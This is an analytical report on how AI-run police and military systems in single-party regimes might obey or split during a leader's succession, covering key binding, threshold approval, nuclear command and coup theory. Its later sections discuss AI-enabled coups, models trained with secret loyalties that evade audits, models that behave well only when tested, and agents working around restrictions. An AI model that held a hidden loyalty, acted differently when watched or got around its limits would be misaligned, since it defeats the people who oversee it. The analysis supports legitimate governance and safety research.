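| System | What it does without an officer | Who runs it | Who builds or maintains it |
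|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese city cameras | Matches faces, raises alarms | Local governments and police | Baidu, Hikvision and many others |
| Xinjiang platform | Lists people to investigate | Regional party leadership and police | State-owned electronics group |
| Shanghai's 206 System | Assesses suspects and evidence | Police, prosecutors and courts | A subsidiary of iFlyTek |
| Chinese army's AI tools | Largely unknown | Army, under the party's military commission | State and private companies |
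| Vietnam's identity systems | Checks identities | Ministry of Public Security | The ministry and Vietnamese companies |
| North Korean phones | Blocks files, saves screenshots | Security and telecommunications agencies | State companies, with Chinese parts |
| Cuban phone network | Filters messages, blocks services | ETECSA, under the communications ministry | ETECSA, with Chinese equipment |

Command in China is more divided than the table shows. A city police chief answers both to the city's party committee and to the police hierarchy above. The secret police have their own ministry. The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, has answered only to the Central Military Commission since 2018. According to a research brief from CSET, the public security ministry, the armed police and the branches of the army each do AI research.

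The party's discipline commission is also adopting AI to find corrupt officials. The translator Cowhig (2026), introducing a Chinese essay on the subject, observes that the effect always depends on who controls the data and who sets the criteria for suspicious behavior. In a succession struggle, those criteria could determine whose allies are investigated.

Xi has tried to overcome this fragmentation. According to NetAskari's *Smart Policing with Chinese Characters*, a "smart policing" program that began around 2017 pushed the provincial police to combine their data. Rinaldi and Mei conclude that Xi has centralized political authority over internal security without unifying the bureaucracy beneath it, and they call AI "a workaround, not a restructuring". AI is meant to help the center see what local agencies are doing, but access to a city's data does not give an official in Beijing command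 of its police.

By October 2024, 89 judicial bodies in China, including 28 courts, had deployed a language model from the contractor iFlyTek. A contractor's engineers may understand a system better than the officials who use it, and may have the access needed to repair it.

### When the top post is vacant

If Xi died tomorrow, the cameras would probably keep working and sending alarms to the same local police stations, because routine surveillance doesn't depend on the general secretary. Trouble would likely start when two contenders each asked the police to follow the other's supporters. Only Xi has authority over both the police and the army, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the army, is now nearly empty, so there would probably be nobody left to settle a dispute between the two forces.

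This division would make it hard to seize the whole apparatus at once, because a contender would have to win over the police ministry, the secret police, the army and several provincial leaders, as in earlier successions. But a contender might not need all of it. Most of the people who decide a succession live and work in Beijing, so the capital's police and the unit that guards the leaders would matter far more than a platform in Xinjiang or a City Brain in Shanghai.

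The company that maintains a system would also face conflicting demands. If one faction told it to close an account and another told it to keep the account open, its managers would have to guess which faction would win, just as officers do. They would have less experience with such choices than officers have, and no troops to protect them.

If To Lam died, Luong Tam Quang would still control Vietnam's identity records, national data center and city police. The army would be the main institution he did not control, and other contenders would have to decide quickly whether to join him or turn to the generals. In North Korea, if Kim Jong Un died, the rival security agencies would each keep their own informers and files but would have no common superior. In Cuba, whoever could give orders to ETECSA could disrupt mobile service for a rival's supporters, though a company reportedly linked to the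 army has owned part of ETECSA since 2011.

Public documents do not show who holds the administrator accounts for any of these systems. They also do not show whether the ministry in Beijing, or a contractor's engineer acting without permission, could lock a city's police out of their own platform. Control over access could matter more than the number of cameras in the first hours after a leader's death.

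## Ways to tie an automated security system to an office, a person or a committee

If machines replaced most police officers and soldiers, a ruling party would have to settle in advance whose orders the machines accept. A system's binding is the technical and legal arrangement that makes it obey one principal and not another. Any account of how a binding would fail during a succession is still a projection, but it can draw on existing work on parts of the problem in cryptography, nuclear command, law and AI research.

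### Five layers of obedience

| Layer | What it settles | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Who has the right to give an order | Parliament, a party congress or the ruler |
| Credentials and signing keys | Whether the machine accepts that the order came from that person | Administrators who issue accounts and keys |
| Ranking of instructions | Which order prevails when two conflict | The system's designers |
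| Training | How an AI model interprets an order, and what it refuses | The team that trains the model |
| Update authority | Which software, permissions and list of commanders the machine uses | Whoever can issue an update that the machine accepts |

Suppose a general secretary orders armed drones to guard the building where the Central Committee meets. The drones accept the order if it carries a valid digital signature, whether or not the law gives him the right to issue it. The signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key could have computed. Each drone stores a matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot produce them. If a rival's order to withdraw arrives with an equally valid signature, a ranking of whose instructions take priority determines which order the drones follow. AI companies already write such rankings. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec places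 the company's own rules above the instructions of businesses that build on its models, and those above users' requests.

Training matters when an AI model has to interpret the order, for instance to decide whether "guard" includes firing on a delegate who refuses to leave. It is the least exact layer, because a trained model follows its rules most of the time, whereas a signature either matches or does not. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping.

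The layers can also conflict. A minister loses his legal authority when the party dismisses him, but his key still works until an administrator cancels it.

### Why update authority overrides the rest

An official with update authority can delete the general secretary's key from the drones, add another, reverse the ranking of instructions and install a differently trained model. The drones would then no longer act on the law, even though it had not changed, and the official would not have to win over any officers.

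A system's maker often has similar power. In September 2026 a US federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

Designers could restrict updates by storing the leader's public key permanently in each machine's chips, where later software could not replace it. This would prevent anyone from tampering with the list of commanders or correcting it, and the machines would have no commander once the leader's key was lost. Any force meant to outlast its leader needs a procedure for changing whom it obeys, and whoever controls that procedure can choose the commander.

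A milder restriction would have the system announce each update to several offices and wait a week before applying it, which would give rivals time to object. But Andropov became general secretary two days after Brezhnev died, so a week's delay could leave the forces tied to the dead leader's key until after his successor took office.

Update authority also has practical limits. Drones that are switched off or out of contact would keep the old list, and guards can arrest the engineer before the update goes out. In the first hours after a leader's death, a person with a valid key may therefore have more power than the person who could cancel it.

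### An office needs someone to certify its holder

Tying the forces to an office is closest to how armies work now, because the commander changes whenever the officeholder does. But software can identify the chair of China's Central Military Commission only from a directory in which someone has entered the name. Human officers can also learn who holds the office by reading a newspaper or noticing who is giving the speeches.

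Incapacity is harder to certify than death, because a leader in a coma still holds office. North Korea recently removed one of the few legal remedies by ending parliament's power, in its current constitution, to recall the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the state office that Kim Jong Un holds (Oh 2026, *Consolidating Kim's Rule*). The chairman can also dismiss the premier and the head of parliament while parliament is in recess, so two of the officials best placed to declare him unfit depend on him for their jobs. The government put the text online in November (Cole 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*).

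38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) adds that parliament elects the chairman for a fixed five-year term. If Kim fell into a coma a year into a term, parliament would have no power to remove him for the remaining four years. The party would probably act anyway, and parliament would never have recalled a healthy Kim under the old text. But a directory tied to the state office would still list him, and the machines would still accept whatever his aides sent with his credentials.

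### A person's keys lapse or pass to someone else

A ruler who distrusts his officials may prefer machines that obey him personally rather than whoever holds his office. Nobody then has to certify that he holds the office, and the machines would still obey him if a plenum dismissed him.

Where the security system is tied to the leader personally, what happens when he dies depends on how the system identifies him. If it requires his living face or fingerprint, the forces are left without a commander. If it requires only a key stored on a card, whoever takes the card commands the forces, perhaps before anyone else learns that he is dead.

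The ruler could avoid both outcomes by registering a successor's key in advance, but this would bring back the crown-prince problem in a worse form. An heir whose key becomes valid at the ruler's death would gain control of the whole force at that moment without having to win over any generals. A false report of the death would give the heir the same control as a true one, so the ruler would also have to trust whoever files the report.

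Personal keys also keep working when their owner's judgment fails. Brezhnev declined for about eight years, and a signing key would have given his orders the same force throughout.

### A committee and threshold approval

If a committee controls the system, one member's death need not leave it without a controller. Cryptography can enforce the committee's decisions through threshold approval, which means an order takes effect only when at least *k* of *n* authorized people approve it. In 1979 the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret key so that any *k* shares are enough to recover it and fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it.

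A small example uses the secret 5 and three members, any two of whom may act. Whoever sets up the system, called the dealer, picks a random number, here 3, and forms the line

f(x) = 5 + 3x (modulo 17)

"Modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The three members receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. The dealer then destroys the line.

Two members can rebuild it, because two points determine a line:

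- Members 1 and 2 find a slope of 11 − 8 = 3, so the secret is 8 − 3 = 5.
- Members 1 and 3 find a slope of (14 − 8) / 2 = 3, and again 8 − 3 = 5.
- Members 2 and 3 find a slope of 14 − 11 = 3, so the secret is 11 − 6 = 5.

Member 1 alone knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 8, modulo 17. Every secret from 0 to 16 fits some slope, so the share reveals nothing about the secret. Real systems use a far larger number than 17. Many also let members sign an order jointly without putting the key together, because anyone who had seen the whole key could use it alone afterward.

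To require four approvals, the dealer uses a cubic curve, which takes four points to determine. With seven members, there are 35 possible groups of four, and 15 of them exclude the leader. Any of those 15 groups could command the forces against his wishes. The choice of threshold decides how many people can seize the system and how many losses would disable it:

| Rule | Fewest people who can act | Losses that lock the system | Could two separate groups both give valid orders? |
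|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| 3 of 7 | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 | No |
| 6 of 7 | 6 | 2 | No |

With seven members, four is the lowest threshold that prevents two separate groups from both commanding the forces. The system still works after losing any three members but locks if it loses a fourth. If each member had a 10 percent chance of being out of reach on a given day, independently of the others, four or more would be missing only 0.3 percent of the time. If each had a 30 percent chance, that figure would rise to 13 percent. In a succession crisis the losses would not be independent, because one faction might arrest four members in a night.

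A 4-of-7 rule for China's Central Military Commission, based on its seven members in 2022, would have locked the system once purges left fewer than four of them, unless the remaining members had enrolled replacements earlier. If nobody had replaced the key, four of the five purged members could also have used their old shares to issue a valid order. Xi Jinping would have needed three other members, including generals he later removed, to approve each use of the forces. He would hardly have accepted such a rule without keeping update authority for himself.

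A ruler could instead require that his own share be among the four needed, but then his death would lock the system even if the other six members were alive. He could also hold extra shares. If he held three of nine shares and the threshold were five, he would need two colleagues to act, and any five of the other six could act without him.

A threshold rule sets how many shares are needed but doesn't determine who belongs on the committee. On the evening of Stalin's death, his colleagues cut the party's Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, from 25 full members to ten. Under a rule requiring 13 of 25 shares, the fifteen excluded members would still have had enough shares to outvote the ten who remained.

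It can also be unclear which committee has final authority. In June 1957, seven of the Presidium's eleven full members turned against Nikita Khrushchev. He insisted that only the Central Committee could remove him. Military aircraft helped bring its members to Moscow, where they kept him in office. An automated security system designed to obey a majority of the Presidium would have followed his opponents' orders.

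A threshold also cannot distinguish free approval from forced approval. A security chief who held four members in custody could force them to give valid approvals. Ordinary threshold systems face less of this pressure. ICANN, the organization that coordinates the internet's address system, keeps one of the internet's most important signing keys at two sites, and at least three of seven appointed officers must be present to unlock it at either site. These officers live in different countries, and detaining them would not give anyone control of a state.

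### A ministry gives its minister the system

Tying the forces to a ministry avoids some of these difficulties. The ministry keeps working when the party leader dies, so its staff can still issue keys and repair software. But the minister appoints the administrators, so in practice he would command the machines until a new leader took over.

Within days of Stalin's death in 1953, the ordinary police and the secret police merged into one ministry under Lavrenty Beria. When his colleagues decided to arrest him that June, they used army officers, among them Marshal Georgy Zhukov, because Beria controlled the police. The arrest succeeded because the army had its own weapons and chain of command. If one ministry had run the software for both the police and the army, Beria's colleagues would have had no independent force to use against him.

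Splitting the machines between two ministries restores that check but could lead to a standoff like the one at the North Korean fishing grounds in 2013. The two systems would also need separate update authorities, or one engineer or supplier could override both.

### A law needs an interpreter

Some legal scholars would bind AI systems to the law itself. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents to obey human laws and refuse actions that would be illegal for a person. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that agents should obey the law even when their instructions conflict with it, and that governments should verify this before giving agents any official power.

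Tying the system to a committee could make some seizures of power harder. China's constitution, for example, forbids the arrest of a parliamentary deputy without the consent of parliament's presidium or, between sessions, its Standing Committee. Many of the country's leaders are deputies, so automated police that followed the law would not detain one of them on a rival's order alone.

The difficulty comes when the law is unclear or two authorities interpret it differently. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, describes a scenario in which an army trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never decides which comes first, and the robots carry out some illegal orders. It also considers a constitutional crisis in which authorities disagree about what is legal, but offers no rule for resolving it.

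In a single-party regime, the party controls whoever interprets the law. China's constitution gives parliament's Standing Committee, rather than the courts, the power to interpret it, and the general secretary is elected under party rules, not state law. North Korean law is tied even more closely to the ruler. According to Oh, the constitution's preamble now calls for organizing all state affairs around the leader's ideas and intentions, and Kim can veto any law that parliament passes. An automated security system that followed North Korean law to the letter would therefore obey Kim.

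Law-following AI also faces a technical objection. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds that legal systems already have categories that could give AI agents duties without making them full legal persons. But she doubts that training can make legal compliance last, because an agent may comply during evaluation and stop when oversight weakens. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), who support law-following AI, call it only a "plausibly desirable" form of technology in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

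### What nuclear command shows

Nuclear command is the nearest precedent, because nuclear states have spent decades designing procedures for obeying a leader who might die within minutes. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the central difficulty the always/never dilemma. The weapons should always work when the right person gives the order and never work otherwise, but measures that serve one aim tend to harm the other.

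Two-person rules help prevent unauthorized use of weapons. In an American missile launch center, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally also requires a second crew elsewhere. The rule guards against a rogue officer but not against the president, who can order a launch alone. It would lose its purpose if two copies of one AI model replaced the officers, since they would usually approve the same orders and share the same faults.

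The Soviet Union prepared for a leader's absence by giving nuclear briefcases to three people: the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. During the coup attempt of August 1991, the plotters cut communications to Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday residence, which disconnected his briefcase while he was still the lawful president. The defense minister, who had another briefcase, was one of the plotters.

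Perimeter, a Soviet system that entered service in 1985, dealt with the death of the whole leadership. Valery Yarynich, a retired officer who had worked on it, later described how it operated:

1. The leadership switched the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the system detected explosions and lost contact with the General Staff, launch authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
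4. Those officers could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

By these accounts, Soviet planners considered a version without the officers and rejected it. They wanted someone to be able to decide against retaliating, even after a nuclear attack.

Under North Korea's 2022 nuclear law, a strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system (Arms Control Association, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*). 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) compares five ways Kim Jong Un could provide for a launch without him.

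| Model | What Kim would arrange | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | An order that commanders carry out if an attack cuts him off | It allows no adjustment to what has happened |
| Devolution | A line of successors who may give the order | It creates rivals, and a successor might choose not to retaliate |
| Delegation | Commanders settle the details once he has ordered a strike | He could die before giving the order |
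| Pre-delegation | Commanders may launch if they lose contact with him | Officers who know too little could launch by mistake |
| Hybrid | Commanders control only short-range weapons | The risks of delegation remain for those weapons |

The analysis concludes that the law comes closest to the automatic model. Kim appoints the members of a command body that assists him from the decision to its execution. The most likely arrangement is a prepared order that the survivors send without review, rather than a decision by a computer. 38 North found nothing in the law about passing command to a successor, which fits a ruler who fears an heir.

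The new Article 89 of North Korea's 2026 constitution gives the chairman of the State Affairs Commission command of the nuclear forces and adds the option of delegating their use to the nuclear command body. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* compares the article with the 2023 text. 38 North thinks it highly probable that the new article changes nothing in practice.

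### Standing orders that outlive a leader

A ruler could leave a comparable order for automated police, for example to seal the capital and detain twenty named people if he went 48 hours without confirming that he was alive. No state is known to have done this, but it would appeal to a ruler who fears a coup, because killing him would no longer stop his forces from acting.

The first weakness is the trigger, because the leader might miss a confirmation if he died, had a fever or a cable broke. Plotters who cut his communications, as the plotters against Gorbachev did, could also set off the order on purpose if the list contained their rivals. A list drawn up years earlier might include the heir he had since chosen.

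The order would also be hard to cancel. If only the ruler could revoke it, the machines would carry out the purge after the ruler's death, even against people the new leadership needed. Letting someone else revoke it would make that person the real commander until a successor took over.

A ruler who ordered a security system to make arrests after his death would also have to decide whether to announce the order. Announcing it might deter a coup, but people who expected to be arrested would have a strong reason to disable the system while he was alive. A secret order would deter nobody. North Korea published its nuclear law because a threat deters only those who know about it.

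Finally, police have to act every day, while a nuclear force may have to act only once. 38 North notes that automatic launch suits only a strategy that has little regard for what happens afterward. After any arrests, somebody would have to decide what to do with the prisoners, and a standing order cannot cover every such decision.

### Open loyalty to one person

A Forethought study distinguishes two ways AI systems could serve an individual. A singular loyalty is open, as when an army buys robots that obey the head of state above everyone else. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve someone other than whoever the system officially serves. The study's main argument about singular loyalty is that even dictators have always depended on people who might refuse an order, and that machines would end this dependence.

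The study recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. It suggests that orders pass through several officials or require approval from more than one high-ranking official, possibly with a judicial veto.

One objection is that this is far off. Forethought itself assumed in April 2025 that the risks depended on AI much more advanced than any that existed then, including robots able to replace soldiers. AI models have improved greatly since, but no country is known to have replaced its soldiers with robots.

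Another objection is that a minority of an army may be unable to defeat the majority. Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, raised it in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Davidson, who co-wrote the study. Davidson cited the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that coups succeed by convincing soldiers that the coup has already succeeded. Most soldiers want to be on the winning side, so a small force that takes the radio station and meets no visible resistance may be enough. Filan also suggested that a coup would be harder if the AI systems had varied loyalties. Davidson replied that 10 percent of them being secretly loyal to the plotter could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing in a confused constitutional crisis.

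That reply depends on how the machines are designed to respond when commanders give contradictory orders. Engineers might well program them to stand still, since this looks like the cautious option. In a succession crisis, that would let whichever faction had a few machines that kept moving take the capital. Singh's mechanism would also work differently in an automated force. Machines with a fixed binding would not switch sides because a coup seemed to be winning, so plotters would have to convince the people who hold the keys and the update authority.

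The study's remedies suit single-party regimes less well than its diagnosis does. Forethought wrote them for democracies and accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of them. A judicial veto offers little protection where the party controls the judges. Shared command and independent suppliers could still appeal to Politburo members who fear one another, as Stalin's heirs feared Beria.

### Why audits can miss a secret loyalty

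A secret loyalty would defeat every method described above, because the system would accept the right keys and follow the right rules until its hidden principal needed it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) classifies these loyalties by when they operate and how they determine the model's actions. Some would operate only in a narrow situation and others all the time. Some would produce one fixed action, while others would let the model judge what serves its principal.

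Researchers disagree somewhat about how close this is. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judge that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme for someone across many situations. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the paper behind the research agenda, reports that researchers can already train loyalties that evade black-box audits, which test a model's answers without looking inside it. Asking the models directly never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what form it took. The two claims are compatible because the demonstrated loyalties are narrow.

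Suspicious behavior can also arise without a plot. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. The company said this was unintended. An auditor who found a security system favoring a minister would likewise be uncertain whether the favoritism was deliberate.

Audits can miss a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances. If it would show in one of every million possible situations, auditors who test 10,000 chosen at random have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. Auditors can choose their tests more cleverly, but a leader's death is hard to simulate convincingly, and a capable model may recognize a test and behave well during it.

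Looking inside a model can help detect a hidden loyalty, but it is not always enough. Security software in a single-party regime would have to contain detailed knowledge about the leaders, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes that investigators may struggle to tell ordinary knowledge of a person from a disposition to serve that person. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model, and auditors found it only when they had enough access to the model.

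The usual advice is to buy from several suppliers and to get the auditing tools from someone other than the system's maker. This leaves a conflict of interest even in the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of Interest* points out that the only agencies positioned to monitor models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which also has great leverage over the companies that build them.

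In a single-party regime, the auditors who check a security system for hidden loyalties would work for the party or for the ministry that owns the machines. They would have little reason to report that a system was secretly loyal to their own superior, and a strong reason to accuse a rival of planting such a loyalty. A security chief could use that accusation to arrest another faction's engineers and take over their system. Few people outside the ministry could check the charge, since anyone with enough access to test the model would also be under the chief's control.

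## How a succession struggle would run under each arrangement

Scenarios for a succession with automated forces are extrapolations from documented cases, not predictions. Automation would mainly remove the officers who have not yet decided whom to obey, whose choices have settled many coups.

### Why undecided officers matter

*Seizing Power* (Singh 2014) gives the best-known explanation. Singh collected data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and spent 300 hours interviewing participants in Ghana. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each individual "has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Earlier writers had treated it as a battle, which the more skillful side wins, or as a violent election, which the more popular side wins. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017)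 reports that most of the officers Singh met said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They backed whoever they expected to win, for their own sake and their soldiers'.

In this example with invented numbers, two colonels command the regiments nearest the capital. Colonel A prefers the plotters and Colonel B prefers the government. If both take the same side, the one who prefers that side gains 2 and the other gains 1. If they split, their regiments fire on each other and both gain 0.

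Suppose each colonel puts the probability that the other will join the coup at *p*.

- A gains 2*p* on average by joining and 1 − *p* by staying loyal, so A joins if *p* is above one third.
- B gains *p* by joining and 2(1 − *p*) by staying loyal, so B joins if *p* is above two thirds.

B will therefore join a coup he dislikes once he is fairly sure that A will. The plotters can recruit him by convincing him that A will join, without changing his opinion of the government.

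This is why plotters rush to the television station and announce that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, Singh said that the Turkish plotters of 2016 made a mistake by having a newscaster read an anonymous statement, because a general who shows his face convinces people that he expects to succeed. King Juan Carlos of Spain defeated a coup in 1981 by condemning it on television in uniform. Singh also regards bloodshed as a sign of weakness, since strong plotters seldom need to shoot.

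Orbach, a historian, accepts Singh's theory in general but thinks it underrates ideology. In the July 1944 plot against Hitler, officers deserted the conspirators when they learned that Hitler was alive, whatever the conspirators told them about support in the army. In Tokyo in February 1936, some senior generals sympathized with a revolt until the emperor ordered them to put it down. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds a case from Singh's research in which plotters in Ghana in 1967 controlled the message but still failed because loyal middle-ranking officers arrested them.

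These objections are relevant to single-party regimes because a Leninist party works hard to create that kind of loyalty. But Singh reported in Good Authority that coups were no less likely to succeed against one-party regimes than against others. His category probably includes many parties much weaker than China's, so the question remains open for the strongest ones.

### What happened in August 1991

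The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed because the plotters wavered, although they included the defense minister and the KGB chief, Vladimir Kryuchkov, and none of the generals they summoned refused to bring troops into Moscow. Kryuchkov had his Alpha commandos surround the home of Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, but never ordered them to detain him, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Russia marks 30th anniversary of failed coup that preceded collapse of USSR*. Yeltsin drove to the Russian parliament, where crowds gathered to defend him.

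The plotters then planned an assault on the building for 1 a.m. and postponed it to 3 a.m. In an account from San José State University, the army waited for the KGB to begin, the KGB waited for the army, and the interior ministry's troops waited for both. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Soviet August Coup still resonates 20 years later* attributes the collapse to Alpha's refusal to storm the parliament. The defense minister also halted his troops after hearing how large the crowd was. Meanwhile, according to Orbach, Yeltsin's side persuaded everyone, including the plotters, that soldiers were deserting the coup in great numbers, though few had.

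Obedient machines would have replaced the commandos who refused and the three forces that waited for one another, but not Kryuchkov, who hesitated before any unit had refused him. A commander reluctant to kill a crowd with troops can be reluctant to do it with drones too. But the plotters hesitated partly because they doubted their troops would obey, and machines would have removed that doubt.

### What is lost when units cannot waver

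*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence, describes two ways security forces limit a government, both of which automation weakens. They can refuse an order, or they can stand aside while somebody else overthrows the rulers.

When soldiers waver, contenders also learn how much support they have. A contender who sees regiments moving to the other side can give up before anyone fires, which helps explain why most coups kill few people. Machines that obey a fixed commander would not provide this warning, so two contenders could each believe they control the capital until their machines meet in the street.

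Soldiers' hesitation also leaves time for a deal. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Russian mercenary company Wagner, sent his men toward Moscow. Komin (2023), in *Who Was Prigozhin Counting On to Back His Failed Mutiny?*, writes that Prigozhin was relying on solidarity from senior army officers. Few units on the road tried to stop him, few joined him, and within a day he accepted a deal and turned back. Machines would have fired on the column if ordered to hold the road and let it through otherwise, and either response would have left little room for a deal.

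Where software only advises officers, Singh's mechanism would still work and might work better. Forethought imagines an army in which most officers consult the same AI adviser. Plotters who hacked the adviser could use it to tell all these officers at once that the coup had succeeded. As with radio broadcasts in earlier coups, each officer would have good reason to think that the others had received the same message.

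Officers also judge a plot by what happened to earlier ones. In the model in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017), a regime that has survived past coup attempts may face no more, however unhappy its officers become, because no officer expects others to join. A newly automated force would have no such record, so the people holding its keys would have to guess how it would behave in a crisis. The first automated succession might therefore be the most dangerous.

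### One vacancy under four bindings

Suppose a general secretary has a stroke on a Monday, never wakes and dies on Thursday. He also chaired the military commission and had not chosen a successor. As in China, a plenum elects the next leader and the Politburo calls the plenum, but the rules name only the general secretary to convene the Politburo. The Standing Committee has six other members, including the minister who runs the police. Machines handle guard duty, patrols and arrests in the capital.

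| The machines obey | Who must act first | Who can block | Where a deadlock or split arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| The military chairman, whoever holds the office | The administrator who records officeholders | The same administrator | Two meetings each elect a chairman |
| The leader personally | Whoever is with him and has his key | Whoever holds update authority | Machines that miss the update keep the old commander |
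| Any four of the seven committee members | Whoever can gather four approvals | Any three of the six survivors | The survivors divide three to three |
| The police ministry | The police minister | The army | Police and army machines receive opposite orders |

If the machines obey an office, the stroke doesn't change whom they obey until the administrator decides whether the leader is incapacitated and, if so, whom to enter as acting chairman. The administrator could be lying or acting on someone else's lie. TheCollector's *The August Coup* describes how Soviet media announced in August 1991 that "ill health" kept Mikhail Gorbachev from his duties and that his vice president was taking over. Gorbachev was well, and the plotters were holding him at his holiday home. Officers could doubt the announcement, but machines would have followed the vice president as soon as someone changed the entry.

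The acting chairman would command the machines until the party selected a successor. He could decide which Central Committee members got past the airport, so he would enter the plenum as the favorite. If the excluded members met elsewhere and elected someone else, the administrator would have to choose between the two claimants, and the machines would begin enforcing that choice within minutes. The winner would have little left to do to consolidate power, though he would want to replace the administrator.

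If the security forces obey the leader personally, the people with physical access to him have an advantage. If the system requires his fingerprint, his aides could still use it while he was in a coma after a stroke, so they would have a reason to hide his condition and prolong his life. They could govern in his name for several days. Once the rest of the leadership found out, selection might go ahead as usual, but the new general secretary could not command the machines until an engineer with update authority registered him. The aides and the new leader would race to reach that engineer. The aides could send machines to detain him, but he could remove the old leader's key before they arrived. After winning, the new leader would probably tie the machines to himself, which would make the next vacancy just as dangerous.

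If four approvals out of seven are enough to command the machines, the group can still give orders when the leader cannot, and nobody has to certify the leader's condition. The first contender to find three allies can act. Selection and enforcement then happen almost together, because the four who agree on a successor can also order the arrest of the other two. Three members who stick together can prevent this, but they cannot command the machines on their own.

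The leader's absence leaves six voters, an even number. If each backed one of two contenders at random, they would split evenly in 20 of 64 cases, or 31 percent. During a deadlock the machines would keep following the last orders they were given, and the contenders would rely on people instead. A few bodyguards at one member's house could break the tie. The winner would consolidate power slowly, since any four colleagues could still use the forces against him. He would want to fill the empty seat with a supporter as soon as possible.

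If the machines obey the police ministry, its minister has the easiest start. He hears of the leader's stroke from the guards, can close the roads without anyone's approval, and can either run for the leadership or trade his support. His colleagues have to accept him, bargain with him or turn to the army. Beria's colleagues had more than three months between Stalin's death and Beria's arrest, and they spent part of it sounding one another out. The colleagues of a minister with an automated police force might have only days to act.

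The danger of a split is also greatest here. If the defense minister sends army machines to protect the plenum and the police minister sends his own, each system will treat the other's machines as intruders. Software written to guard buildings from criminals would decide whether the two sides fight. Human soldiers and policemen could at least have talked to one another. If the police minister does not become general secretary, whoever does will depend on him until he can be dismissed, and dismissing him may be the new leader's riskiest order of the first year.

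### Moscow, Pyongyang and Hanoi with machines

Three real transfers of power can be reimagined with machines in place of ordinary officers and soldiers, while the people at the top and their formal authority stay the same.

In Moscow in 1982, the KGB's new chairman, Vitaly Fedorchuk, would have commanded its machines, and the defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, would have commanded the army's, until the party had a new leader. Andropov would have lost his informal hold over his former KGB subordinates, but Ustinov supported him, so he would probably still have had the stronger forces behind him. CIA analysts wrote before Brezhnev's death that a sudden jump to a younger leader would require strong support from the military and the KGB, which with machines would have meant the consent of Ustinov and Fedorchuk.

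The bigger difference would have been in the Politburo's reasons for choosing Andropov. Robert Gates wrote in his memo for the CIA (1982) that the party wanted Andropov's toughness without an old dictator's "tendency to shoot his colleagues". Andropov's colleagues could take that risk because he would need many people's help to shoot anyone. The CIA noted in a separate paper that he was indebted to Ustinov and to Volodymyr Shcherbytsky, who had chaired the Politburo meeting, and expected Chernenko and the prime minister, Nikolai Tikhonov, to restrain him. If election had also given Andropov command of obedient machines, he would still have owed his backers but needed them far less once in office. By the CIA's estimate of who backed whom, two changed votes would have elected Chernenko, and fear of a strong leader with such forces could easily have changed them.

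The North Korean succession would have changed more. Machines that obeyed the supreme commander would have had no one to obey for nearly two weeks after Kim Jong Il died, unless someone used his credentials. Someone would have needed those credentials to give the reported order for troops to return to their bases before his death was announced. Once Kim Jong Un held the title, he would no longer have needed Ri Yong-ho to introduce him to the commanders. Much of his rapid turnover of generals would also have been pointless, because machines do not become attached to a general.

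Jang Song-thaek's men could not have turned soldiers away from the fishing grounds if the guards had been machines that ranked Kim's orders above Jang's. If that confrontation made Jang intolerable to Kim, then without it he might have lived longer, or Kim might have retired him quietly. But the tribunal's complaints were mostly about money and followers, and Jang would still have had both. Kim could also have arrested him with less preparation, so it is hard to say whether Jang would have been safer.

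In Vietnam's 2024 succession, AI-controlled security forces would have made the least difference to the Central Committee vote, because investigations had already removed nearly all of To Lam's rivals and he needed no troops to win. They would have had more effect on the presidency. Vietnam's president is formally commander of the armed forces, but the title carries little weight as long as generals take their orders from the party. If the AI systems had followed the constitution literally, To Lam would have gained command of the army when he became president in May, two months before Nguyen Phu Trong died.

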